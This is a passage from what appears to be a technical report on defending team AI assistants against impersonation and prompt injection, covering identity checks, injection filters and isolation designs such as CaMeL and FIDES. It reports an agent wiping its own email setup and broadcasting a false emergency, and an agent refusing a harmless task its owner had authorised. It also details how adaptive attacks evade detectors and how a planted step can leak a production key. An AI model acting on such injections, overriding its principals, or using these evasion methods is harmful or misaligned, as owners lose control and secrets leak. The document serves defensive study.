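For the held deployment, obeying a false request might delay the team by one night, while ignoring a genuine one might release a fault that does twenty times as much damage. With H = 1 and B = 20, the assistant should hold the deployment if the request has more than about a 5% chance of being genuine. For the new administrator, obeying a false request could lose the team its cloud account, while refusing a genuine one only causes a delay until the request is confirmed. With H = 100 and B = 1, the assistant would need to be 99% sure that the request is genuine. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would put the two thresholds far apart.

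Attackers usually want an assistant to do more than it should, so an unverified request for more power is less likely to be genuine. The probability that the request is genuine, p, is therefore lower in the cases where the threshold for acting is highest, which widens the gap between them.

Many requests for caution don't depend on the sender's authority. If a stranger warns that a deployment will break the login page, the assistant can treat the warning as information and wait while it investigates, as it could have decided to do without the message. A stranger's message is not sufficient grounds for anyone to grant administrative access.

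OpenAI's rules for long tasks have a similar asymmetry. Only the original user or developer can approve an action outside the agreed scope, but an assistant that delegates work must make sure the other agents respect requests to stop work. When a user's goals are unclear, the assistant should try to avoid irreversible harm.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested whether agents asked to check the free disk space on a server would obey a notice there telling AI agents to stay out. In some runs, the system prompt included a statement that the server's owner had authorised the check. Claude Code treated the notice as more authoritative and stopped anyway.

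That was the cautious choice, but the task was harmless and the credentials worked, so if the prompt was true, the owner lost a legitimate answer. Anyone who can put a notice on a server could also use it to keep such an assistant away, as an intruder might want to do.

Some dangerous requests also sound cautious. The email to Doug and Mira warned them about an impostor, but obeying it would have cut off their real owner. In another of Shapira's cases, Ash wiped its own email set-up to try to protect a secret that a non-owner had told it, but the email containing the secret was still on the mail provider's server, and Chris had to reinstall the program. Ash's false emergency broadcast was also supposed to protect people.

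An assistant therefore has to judge a request by its effects. It should apply the lower standard of proof to a pause that the operator can lift in the morning, but not to deleting files, locking someone out or sending a warning to hundreds of people, whatever reason the sender gives. Even a pause can help an attacker if tonight's deployment would fix a security hole. The team's assistant should hold the deployment and immediately tell the head of engineering through an account it already knows to be hers, so that a false request delays the deployment by minutes rather than a whole night.

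## Checking who sent a request

A team can give its assistant better evidence of identity than a name in a chat window. A request should pass three separate checks. Authentication establishes who sent it, authorisation establishes what that person may ask for, and an integrity check establishes whether anyone has altered it since it was sent. A guest posing as the head of engineering should fail authentication. An intern who asks the assistant to delete the customer database is a genuine colleague but should fail authorisation. If someone changes a server address in an engineer's message before it reaches the assistant, the message should fail the integrity check, even though the engineer is real and may give such orders.

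*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) defines the first two terms in much the same way. Its third term is auditability, which lets everyone involved verify that claims and credentials have not been altered.

### Why the checks belong in software

A language model is poorly suited to making these checks. The chat service records which account posted a message, and an ordinary program can test a digital signature, but the model receives the results only if software adds them to the prompt. A sender may also persuade the model to ignore a rule. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes guidance from specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They warn that an assistant told to show users only the data they are allowed to see will reveal more if someone persuades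 it to. They want software to apply the user's existing permissions when it fetches the data, so that forbidden records never enter the prompt.

For the team assistant, the harness would take the sender's account ID from the chat service, look it up in a staff list and keep the result outside the prompt. When the model requests a tool call, a separate program would check whether the sender is allowed to make that call. The model should not supply the sender's identity in the call, because injected text could then make it name the head of engineering as the sender.

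### Account IDs and signed messages

A stable account ID proves which account sent a message, if the chat service is working properly. It would have exposed the copied name that fooled Ash on Discord, but it can't show who is using the account. SC Media's *Phishing the agent* reports a test by Okta, which sells identity software, in which researchers simulated the takeover of a Telegram account that controlled an OpenClaw agent. The agent refused to put a token in the chat, but the researchers then got it to take and post a screenshot that showed the token.

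A signed message gives stronger evidence of who sent it. The sender's device uses a private key to compute a signature from the exact text, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed those words and that nobody has changed them since. A thief who has only the chat password can't produce one, but malware on the sender's laptop might.

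An attacker can also replay a signed message. If the head of engineering signs "Yes, deploy it" on Monday, the signature will still be valid when someone resends the message on Friday, after the team has found a fault. The signed text therefore needs to include the particular action, the recipient, an expiry time and a number that the receiving software will accept only once.

*Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a user's signed approval contains a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details of the purchase. If the details change, the fingerprint no longer matches. Other researchers have made each approval valid only once, so that an attacker can't reuse it. *Provable Authority* also proposes checking the organisation's current record of who may approve what, because a person with a valid signature may have lost that authority after changing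 jobs.

### Email authentication

Mail servers can use three standards to check whether a message comes from the domain in its sender's address, the part after the @ sign. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, and DKIM has the sending system sign the message. DMARC requires the domain in the visible address to match one that passed SPF or DKIM, and lets the domain's owner publish how they want mail that fails to be handled.

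An email that passes authentication was authorised by its domain, but the pass doesn't prove which person wrote it, because that depends on how well the domain's mail system separates its users. Mail from a stolen mailbox passes, as does mail from a lookalike domain that the attacker has just registered or from a free account in the head of engineering's name. The harness therefore has to compare the full address with one it already holds.

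Some legitimate email fails authentication checks. Forwarding changes the server that delivers a message, and a mailing list that adds a footer can break the signature. An operator who responds by accepting messages that fail can also let forged ones through.

### Confirmation over a second channel

The assistant's software can also ask the supposed sender to confirm a request through a second channel, such as an app on their phone. An approval proves that whoever controls that channel agreed to what the screen showed. The software must use contact details it held before the request arrived, because an impostor could supply their own phone number. The second channel must also be independent of the first. Doug and Mira checked a story about a stolen Discord account by messaging that same account. A thief with someone's unlocked laptop may control both their chat and their email.

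If the model writes the confirmation message, planted text might lead it to describe releasing a password as routine maintenance. Ordinary software should instead build the message from the tool call, showing what will happen and where any data will go.

People also approve things without reading them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards institute, compares this with attacks that send login prompts to someone's phone until they tap "approve" to make them stop. Assistants that ask for approval too often train their users to do the same. NIST adds that an assistant that can ask its user questions might ask for a password, which would let it impersonate the user. A confirmation should therefore never require anyone to type a secret into the chat.

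### Signed and tagged prompts

A harness can pass the result of an identity check to the model by adding a secret tag to instructions from verified senders. The operator then trains or tells the model to obey only tagged text. StruQ's reserved tokens work similarly, since its filter prevents strangers from typing them.

The tag is only as reliable as the check that precedes it. If the harness tags everything from the head of engineering's account, it also tags messages from an attacker who has taken over that account. An attacker who gets the model to repeat its prompt may learn the tag and forge it, unless the harness changes the tag often or removes it from incoming text.

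Even if nobody can forge a tag, the model still reads the untagged text and may follow instructions in it. The optimised attacks on StruQ worked without forging any tokens. Software could verify signatures and discard everything unsigned, but then the assistant couldn't read bug reports from strangers, which is part of its job.

### How a token records that an assistant acts for someone

Once the harness knows who is asking, it has to act on other systems for that person. The usual standard for this is OAuth, which also lets a calendar app read someone's calendar without their password. An engineer signs in to the company's login service and approves certain permissions for the assistant. The login service then issues a token, which the harness presents with each request.

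OAuth doesn't fix what a token contains. With a common signed format and an extension called Token Exchange, it can identify both the person and the assistant:

| Field in the token | Value in this case | What the receiving service can check |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The engineer | Whose authority the request uses |
| Actor | The team assistant | Which program is acting for her |
| Audience | The deployment service | Whether the token is meant for this service |
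| Scope | Deploy the payments service | Whether it covers this action |
| Expiry | Ten minutes from now | Whether it is still valid |

South and colleagues build on this with a proposal that would let an outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the person granted it the necessary permissions. Their delegation credential also describes the agent's properties and the limits on its use. For example, when a user asks an assistant to book a flight, the booking service would store the user's credit card and enforce a spending limit, so the user wouldn't have to put the card number and budget in the prompt. The limit would hold even if the model lost track of the budget or an attacker manipulated it into choosing a more expensive ticket.

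If a team gives its assistant one shared service account with permission to do everything anyone might ask for, it loses the information in the first row of the table. The deployment service receives the same credential whether the request came from the head of engineering or a guest, so it can't treat them differently, and its log identifies only the assistant. If the assistant uses an engineer's own login instead, the team loses the information in the second row. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that the log then shows that an employee's account did something, but not whether the employee or an agent did it.

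Many tokens work for whoever holds them. Kovalsky's *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here* reports that in August 2025 attackers stole the OAuth tokens of Drift, an AI sales chat agent, and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations. NIST recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires the program presenting a token to prove that it also holds a private key, so a stolen token is useless without that key. This does not protect against a hijacked assistant, because its harness has both the token and the key and uses them correctly.

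#### Assistants that serve several people

A token with one subject works better for an assistant with one user than for one in a team chat. If the head of engineering starts a task and a guest adds a comment halfway through, both messages are in the prompt when the model chooses its next tool call. The harness can identify who started the task but not whose words led to the call. It could allow only actions that everyone in the conversation is permitted to take, which is safe but would make the assistant almost useless whenever a guest is present.

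*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an October 2025 white paper by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues for the OpenID Foundation, lists agents that act for several users as an unsolved problem. The foundation maintains OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth. In March 2026, a group at the foundation told NIST that people and agents expect detailed answers from identity systems that are still maturing (OpenID Foundation, 2026).

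### When one assistant calls another

Authority should shrink each time one assistant passes work to another. If P₀ is the set of things the engineer may do, P₁ the set her token allows the team assistant, and P₂ the set it passes to a second assistant, then

P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀,

where ⊆ means that the set on the left contains nothing that the set on the right lacks. The engineer may read logs, deploy code and read production keys. She lets the team assistant read logs and deploy. When it asks a second assistant to summarise a log, it should pass on only the right to read that log, for a few minutes. An instruction planted in the log could then hijack the second assistant without giving the attacker any way to deploy through it.

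*What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires* describes agent A calling agent B, which calls a service. In practice, the service often receives only B's credential, without the limits that the original user set. If B has broad access, A's user can obtain things through B that they could not have requested directly, which is an example of Hardy's confused deputy. Token Exchange can list the earlier agents in the chain, but the list is only for the record and plays no part in access decisions. The login service therefore has to issue a narrower token at each step. NIST points to a draft standard, Transaction Tokens, that is meant to carry the limits along the whole chain.

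Assistants also need to authenticate each other. South and colleagues give the example of a hospital's agent that sends a claim to an insurer's agent. Without mutual authentication, a third agent could pose as the hospital and submit false claims. Mutual authentication lets the insurer's agent verify that the claim came from the hospital's agent, but not whether a planted sentence in a patient's file changed the amount.

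Narrower tokens don't fix that problem either. Each agent can limit the permissions it passes down the chain, but it still reads the text that comes back. A hijacked log summariser can't deploy anything, but it can report that the log contains a recommendation to deploy, and the team assistant that reads the report still has permission to do so.

### Where the official work stands

On 17 February 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* gives its three priorities as standards led by industry, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. (The centre seems to have a new name since a September executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

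The most relevant project belongs to another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds working examples from commercial products. Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed it in February 2026 in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action and how to handle actions "on behalf of" a person. They planned to start with agents inside a company and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later, so the initial work would cover the team's own assistant but not another company's bot in the team chat.

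More than 600 responses arrived. In September NIST finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse. On 27 October it published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be kept in a record it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't yet meet every principle.

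The project is at an early stage. In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* offered a summary of the comments and invited more, and a draft project description was still to come. NCCoE plans to finish with a practice guide that includes example systems and build details. Until then, a team can use established parts such as OAuth and short-lived tokens, but has to design the rest of the chain itself.

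### A request for the production key

Suppose someone in the team chat, using the head of engineering's name, asks the assistant for the key to the live payments database. Company policy allows the head of engineering to have it. The table shows the result of each check if the sender were a guest who copied her name, a thief using her chat account, or the head of engineering herself.

| Check | Guest with her name | Thief in her account | Head of engineering |
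|---|---|---|---|
| Account ID | Refuse | Accept | Accept |
| Signed message | Refuse | Refuse, unless the thief has her signing key | Accept |
| Email authentication, if the request came by email | Refuse a forged company address, but pass a lookalike domain | Accept, if the thief also has her mailbox | Accept |
| Confirmation on her phone | Refuse | Refuse, unless the thief has her phone or she approves without reading | Accept |
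| Tagged prompt | No tag | Tag | Tag |
| Permission for this account | Refuse | Accept | Accept |

Checking the account ID is enough to stop the guest and takes almost no effort. Stopping the thief requires a signature or a confirmation, which takes the real head of engineering a few seconds whenever she needs a key. The team could also keep keys out of the chat by having a separate program deliver them straight to the servers that need them, so the assistant never has a key to reveal.

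Suppose the request really does come from the head of engineering. She forwards a supplier's guide to moving the payments database to new servers and asks the assistant to follow it. Before she forwarded it, an attacker added a step that sends the production key to the attacker's server. Her account ID is correct, and her signature is valid and covers the guide, which nobody has changed since she forwarded it. She has the authority to order the move, and she confirms on her phone that she wants it. Because she passes every check, the assistant follows the guide and sends the key to the attacker.

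If a confirmation showed the key's destination, she might notice that the address was wrong, but she would probably check it against the guide. Training the model to respect the order of authority may not help either, because she gave the guide her authority when she told the assistant to follow it.

The checks identify the person who passed the text on, but someone else wrote the harmful step. Booth and colleagues include tracking the sources of prompts and data among the project's areas of interest. With a record of those sources, the harness could treat the guide as the supplier's text even though it arrived in the head of engineering's message, and refuse to let it determine where a key is sent.

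## Filters that try to detect injected instructions

The supplier's altered guide passed every identity check. A filter instead looks for signs of a planted instruction in the text itself or in what the assistant tries to do after reading it.

### Classifiers on incoming text

A classifier is a second, usually much smaller model that processes each tool result before the assistant does. Its developers train it on harmless text and known injections. It scores each result, and the harness blocks any result above a threshold. Meta's PromptGuard, ProtectAI's detector and a research model called PIGuard work this way. Google sells a similar service, Model Armor, whose design is proprietary.

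Some developers ask a large language model whether a text contains an injection. Perplexity filters flag text to which a language model assigns a very low probability, because programs that optimise an attack token by token often produce gibberish. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret word to repeat and tells it to ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. *PVDetector* (2026) also lists a method that looks for attacks in the model's attention, the internal weighting of one token against another.

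The supplier's guide would be hard for any of these filters to assess. It consists of instructions, so finding an instruction in it does not show that the instruction was injected, and a step that sends a key to a server looks much like the steps around it.

### Spotlighting

Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the assistant's own model can recognise it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text, and the system prompt tells the model not to obey any instructions between them. Datamarking puts a special character between all the words. Encoding converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which capable models can read.

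Microsoft researchers tested these techniques on 1,000 documents containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, datamarking cut the attack's success rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 still performed well.

Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting because an attacker who learns the delimiter can type it to make the untrusted passage appear to end. For datamarking, they suggest a fresh random mark each time. A mark of k characters drawn from a set of N is hard to forge because an attacker has a 1 in Nᵏ chance of guessing it. However, the model can still follow an instruction in text that carries the correct mark.

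### Running the task again without the user's request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the idea that a hijacked assistant will do what the planted text says regardless of what the user asked. Their software tests for this at each step:

1. The assistant reads the tool results and proposes its next tool call.
2. The software gives the same results to the model again, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one, such as to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
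3. It stores any tool calls that the model makes in this second run.
4. It compares the assistant's proposed call with the stored ones. If two are close enough in meaning, it stops the assistant before the call goes out.

On AgentDojo, MELON reduced the average success rate of four fixed attacks on GPT-4o from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also roughly doubled the number of model calls, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 80% to 68%. MELON compares only tool calls, so it can miss attacks that work through the assistant's reply alone, for instance by persuading the user to buy something expensive. These made up 73% of the 66 attacks it missed across three models.

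MELON raised nine false alarms on GPT-4o, all on requests to follow instructions from elsewhere, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these requests really are dangerous. They have a point, but it would probably also stop the assistant at the first legitimate step of the supplier's guide, because the second run would follow the guide too.

The paper calls the defence provable, on the strength of a version that averages the results of n second runs, each with a different neutral request. If an attack gets an average similarity score of μ and the alarm threshold is θ, the chance of missing it is at most

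exp(−2n(μ − θ)²).

With 100 runs, μ = 0.7 and θ = 0.5, the bound is about 0.03%. But it assumes that the runs are independent and that μ is above the threshold θ. If an attacker finds text that takes effect only alongside the user's real request, μ falls below θ and extra runs don't help.

### Checks on proposed actions and replies

A filter can also ignore the incoming text and compare each proposed action with the user's request. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes several such checks. Task Shield tests whether every tool call serves the user's stated goal. Progent and DRIFT use the request to determine which calls to permit, and DRIFT also has a language model judge whether an instruction conflicts with the task. A model used this way can misjudge a well-written injection.

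Ordinary code can also check the assistant's replies. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups holding planted secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a program that checked replies before delivery let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks. The result may not hold for every secret or channel, since Guan got stolen tokens past GitHub's scanner by encoding them. Checking replies also doesn't stop the assistant from making a harmful deployment.

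### Why a fixed set of attacks overstates protection

Developers often test a defence on a list of known attacks. For example, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *pikit*, separately tested nine ways of changing the prompt to protect a coding agent that ran on an unnamed model. They did not adapt the attacks to the defences. The attacks' success rate fell from 6.00% to 1.69% on average, and from 6.05% to 0.96% with spotlighting.

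Testing a filter on a fixed list of attacks estimates the average chance that an attack on the list gets past the filter and steers the assistant. An attacker can write texts that aren't on the list and needs only one with a high chance of success. Running the list more often makes the average more precise but gives almost no information about the highest chance of success an attacker could achieve. If the developers also trained the filter on similar attacks, even the average will make the filter look better than it is.

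A filter's good score may also be due to the model's own resistance to attacks. Ma and colleagues found that a standard fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so a filter that did nothing would have scored almost perfectly in that test.

Even sophisticated attacks can be a weak test of a defence if they were developed without taking it into account. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes one experiment in which researchers optimised attacks against an undefended Gemini 2.0 and then tried them on the defended version.

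An adaptive evaluation puts the defence inside the loop. The attacker proposes a text, tries it on the defended assistant, keeps the most promising attempts and revises them. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, did this for eight defences. To beat a detector, their program searched for a string that minimised

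αL₁ + (1 − α)L₂,

where L₁ falls as the assistant becomes more likely to call the attacker's tool, L₂ falls as the detector becomes more likely to pass the text, and α sets the balance between them. (When the two models split text into different tokens, the program worked on the two goals in turn.)

The adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight defences. A trained classifier caught 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adaptive attacks on an agent running Vicuna-7B and 10% of those on an agent running Llama3-8B. A perplexity filter caught 65% of ordinary optimised strings, but only 1% of those written to read naturally. Both agents ran on small models that are now old, and the test had 100 cases. The attacker also had full access to the agent and the detector, which is much more than a stranger writing to a commercial assistant has.

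### "The Attacker Moves Second"

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied the same method to 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For each defence they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work from four methods:

- Gradient search uses the model's internals to find tokens that make the wanted output more likely.
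- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model and rewards it for success.
- Evolutionary search has one language model rewrite the best attempts so far while another scores them.
- People write attacks by hand.

The next table gives the results of evolutionary search on AgentDojo, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. "Repeated request" is a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The first four columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

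| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median attempts to first success | Ordinary tasks completed | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Repeated request | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
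| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |

Against Llama 3.3 70B defended by MELON, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without details of how MELON worked. When given those details, the attacking model wrote text that made the assistant behave differently when it was only summarising, and success rose to 95%. MELON's error bound assumes that injected text does not have this effect.

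The other five defences did no better. Meta's improved SecAlign model failed in 96% of scenarios, although AgentDojo's fixed attacks had reportedly succeeded against it only 2% of the time. Attacks generated by reinforcement learning beat StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case tested. Against StruQ, they mostly imitated system messages. RPO, a tuned warning prompt, failed 98% of the time, and Circuit Breakers, a training method, failed 100% of the time. Both are meant to stop users from obtaining harmful content, which is a different problem from prompt injection.

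The paper's summary, that attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences, fits Gemini much better than GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but they didn't try it. Even with no defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time, so a fixed test on that model couldn't have shown whether a filter was effective.

When Nasr and colleagues tested classifiers, they gave the attacker the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a real target wouldn't reveal. Their description of spotlighting matches delimiting, the version that spotlighting's inventors advise against, so another version, datamarking with random marks, might do better. The study tested whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort an ordinary criminal would need to break it.

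#### The human contest

More than 500 people took part in a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and together they beat every challenge. The evolutionary search also attempted 29 of the scenarios and succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every one. That comparison favours the crowd, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search outperformed the other two.

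Most individual submissions failed, with or without a defence. In one challenge against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it. The difference is poor evidence that the filter helps attackers, because contestants varied widely in skill and chose where to direct their attempts.

### A weaker attacker in 2026

Ma and colleagues gave their attacker far less help. It wasn't told which defence the assistant used, only how often each text succeeded. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had six rounds to improve the text. Against an assistant running on GPT-4o mini, this raised the success rate from 0% to 28.0% with PIGuard, from 7.2% to 15.4% with ProtectAI and from 12.6% to 33.4% with DataFilter, which cleans suspicious text instead of rejecting it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate with PIGuard rose only to 4.6%.

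With PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the whole action and 54.2% of the time when the user left the choice of action to a document. In the second case, the attacker can write the injection as ordinary data that doesn't look like a command. A request to find out why a deployment failed and fix it also leaves the choice of action to what the assistant reads.

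The checks on actions held up better. On GPT-4o mini, the attack success rate against DRIFT rose from 2.6% to 6.4%, and the rate against Progent reached 7.7%. But DRIFT reduced ordinary task completion by 18 percentage points, while Progent reduced it by at most 7 on any model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that developers have mostly tested this newer kind of defence on fixed attacks too.

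### A hundred false alarms for each attack

Suppose the team's assistant receives 10,000 messages a day and one is an attack. A filter detects 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. On an average day it finds 0.99 attacks and raises about 100 false alarms (1% of 9,999), so only about one alert in a hundred is genuine. In general, if π is the share of messages that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are genuine is

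dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π)).

For half the alerts to be genuine, the false positive rate f would have to be about 0.01%. If the filter blocks what it flags, the team loses 100 bug reports and customer emails a day. If it only warns, someone has to spend more than three hours a day reading them, at two minutes each.

Published false-alarm rates are often much higher than 1%. On AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, Zhu and colleagues measured 9.28% for MELON and 61.86% for a trained classifier. GPT-4o, used as a detector, raised no false alarms, but a filter with a true rate of 1% would also raise none on 97 tasks more than a third of the time. With 10,000 harmless messages a day, that filter would flag about 100 of them. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless messages in a row without a false alarm.

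An adaptive attacker worsens the ratio of false alarms to detected attacks, because the filter catches fewer attacks while the false alarms continue. If the detection rate dropped to 1%, as it did for one classifier in Zhan's study, the team would see about 10,000 false alarms for each attack found.

### The case for filters

Filters do increase the work an attacker has to do. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of attempts before the first success rose from 13 with no defence to 46 with PIGuard, and on GPT-5 Mini it rose from 58 to 110 with MELON. These medians exclude the scenarios where the search never succeeded, so they understate the extra work. Still, 46 automated attempts take little effort for an attacker who can practise on a private copy, as Khan did with Cline's repository. The increase matters more if the attacker has to send every attempt to the real assistant as an issue or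 email.

Those repeated attempts also make alerts more useful than the base-rate example suggests. If each message had an independent 10% chance of being flagged, a filter would flag at least one of an attacker's 46 messages with a probability of about 99% (1 − 0.9⁴⁶). Several alerts about one sender would stand out among scattered false alarms. This is only a calculation, though, because the experiments measured whether attacks succeeded and did not measure whether anyone read an alert and acted in time.

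In tests, some filters stopped copied attacks much better than others. Against the fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON cut the attack's success rate from 30% to zero and ProtectAI halved it, but PromptGuard and Model Armor barely changed it. In Ying's tests, a detector that searched for known phrases caught none of 315 planted texts. The cloud providers' filters missed nearly all of Shah's poisoned logs.

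Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defence, because they are easy to add and can block "some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks". Models like GPT-5 Mini already resist many of those attacks without a detector, so detectors help most when the model is easier to fool. PIGuard gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the best protection in the table, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 74% to 39%.

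## System designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

Filters are meant to keep planted instructions away from the model, but the assistant may still act on any that get through. Some system designs instead assume that planted text will reach a model, and limit what can happen next. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, state the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger an action with harmful side effects. These side effects include harm done through the model's reply, which could contain a link that sends private data out of the system.

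They doubt that a general-purpose assistant built on current models can reliably meet this standard. To handle any request, such an assistant has to choose its actions based on what it reads, so an attacker can influence those actions through the text. They therefore propose six patterns for narrower assistants.

### Six patterns

| Pattern | What the assistant may do | What it gives up or leaves open |
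|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Translate a request into one of a fixed set of actions | The model never sees the results, so it can't respond to them |
| Plan, then execute | Fix a list of tool calls before reading untrusted text, then carry them out | Planted text can't add a call but can change what goes into one |
| Map-reduce | Have a separate model read each document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no, then combine the answers | A document can misrepresent itself but can't affect how the others are read |
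| Dual LLM | Plan and use tools with one model, and read untrusted text with another that has no tools | The planning model can't see the text, and the other model's answers may be false |
| Code, then execute | Write a program that calls tools and sends untrusted text to models without tools | Handles more complex tasks, but values in the program may still be false |
| Context minimisation | Turn the user's request into, say, a database query, then delete the request from the prompt | The reply can't take account of anything the query left out |

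Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. Under the second pattern, the plan is to read the calendar and send one email to the boss's address. Text planted in a calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can change what the email says. In the map-reduce pattern, an assistant that collects invoices for the accounts department has a model check each file separately. An attacker can get a malicious file accepted as an invoice, but they could have done the same with a fake invoice.

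In the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and stores its answer under a name such as "address". A planning model can use that name in a tool call without seeing the answer, and an ordinary program fills in the real value when it makes the call.

Context minimisation addresses a different threat, a malicious user. A customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote might add an instruction to offer a huge discount. If the software deletes the customer's message after the model looks up the current offers, the model won't see the instruction when it writes its reply.

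### CaMeL

CaMeL is a design of the program-writing kind that Debenedetti and others at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works and give a short sample program. In a task like theirs, a user asks the assistant to find Bob's email address in the team chat and tell him that the meeting is at three:

1. The planning model receives the user's request but none of the chat messages. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the message.
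2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the chat messages and tags them with their source and with who may read them.
3. The interpreter gives the messages to the quarantined model, which has no tools, and asks for Bob's address.
4. It stores the answer as a variable that carries the tags of the messages. The planning model never sees the value.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

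If one of the chat messages contains an instruction to delete the customer database, nothing is deleted, because the program has no such step. CaMeL protects the control flow, meaning which calls happen and in what order.

Planted text can still affect the data flow, the values that pass from one step to the next. A guest could post a false address for Bob, and separating the two models would not prevent the message from going there. CaMeL adds the tags and policies for this reason. One of the policies in *CaMeLoT* would stop this attack by forbidding direct messages to a recipient whose address came from an untrusted source.

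It would also stop the task, because Bob's real address comes from the same chat and has the same tag as the false one. The tags record where a value came from, not whether it is true. The operator has to decide whether to trust the channel, require the user's approval or have the assistant refuse.

### Information-flow labels in FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES puts more emphasis on labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the assistant combines two pieces, x and y, the result is untrusted if either of them is, and only people who may read both may read it:

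readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y),

where ∩ means the people who are in both groups. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one file and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a summary of both.

The software then uses the labels to enforce policies. One rule lets the assistant take a consequential action only if trusted data alone led to the action and its arguments. Another lets it send information only if every recipient is allowed to read it. This second rule limits the damage even when an injection works, because a hijacked assistant still couldn't send a salary file to a stranger.

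These rules would block much of an ordinary assistant's useful work. After the assistant reads one email from a stranger, its whole prompt is untrusted, and so is everything it decides afterwards. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results in variables and showing the planning model the rest. Its planning model also chooses one action at a time, whereas CaMeL's writes the whole program at the start.

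Sometimes the planning model needs to know something about the hidden text. For example, a user might ask the assistant to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. FIDES can limit a quarantined model to answering yes or no, and show that answer to the planning model. A yes or no can't contain an instruction, so a policy may allow the planning model to act on it. The quarantined model then puts the details of the meeting in another variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool.

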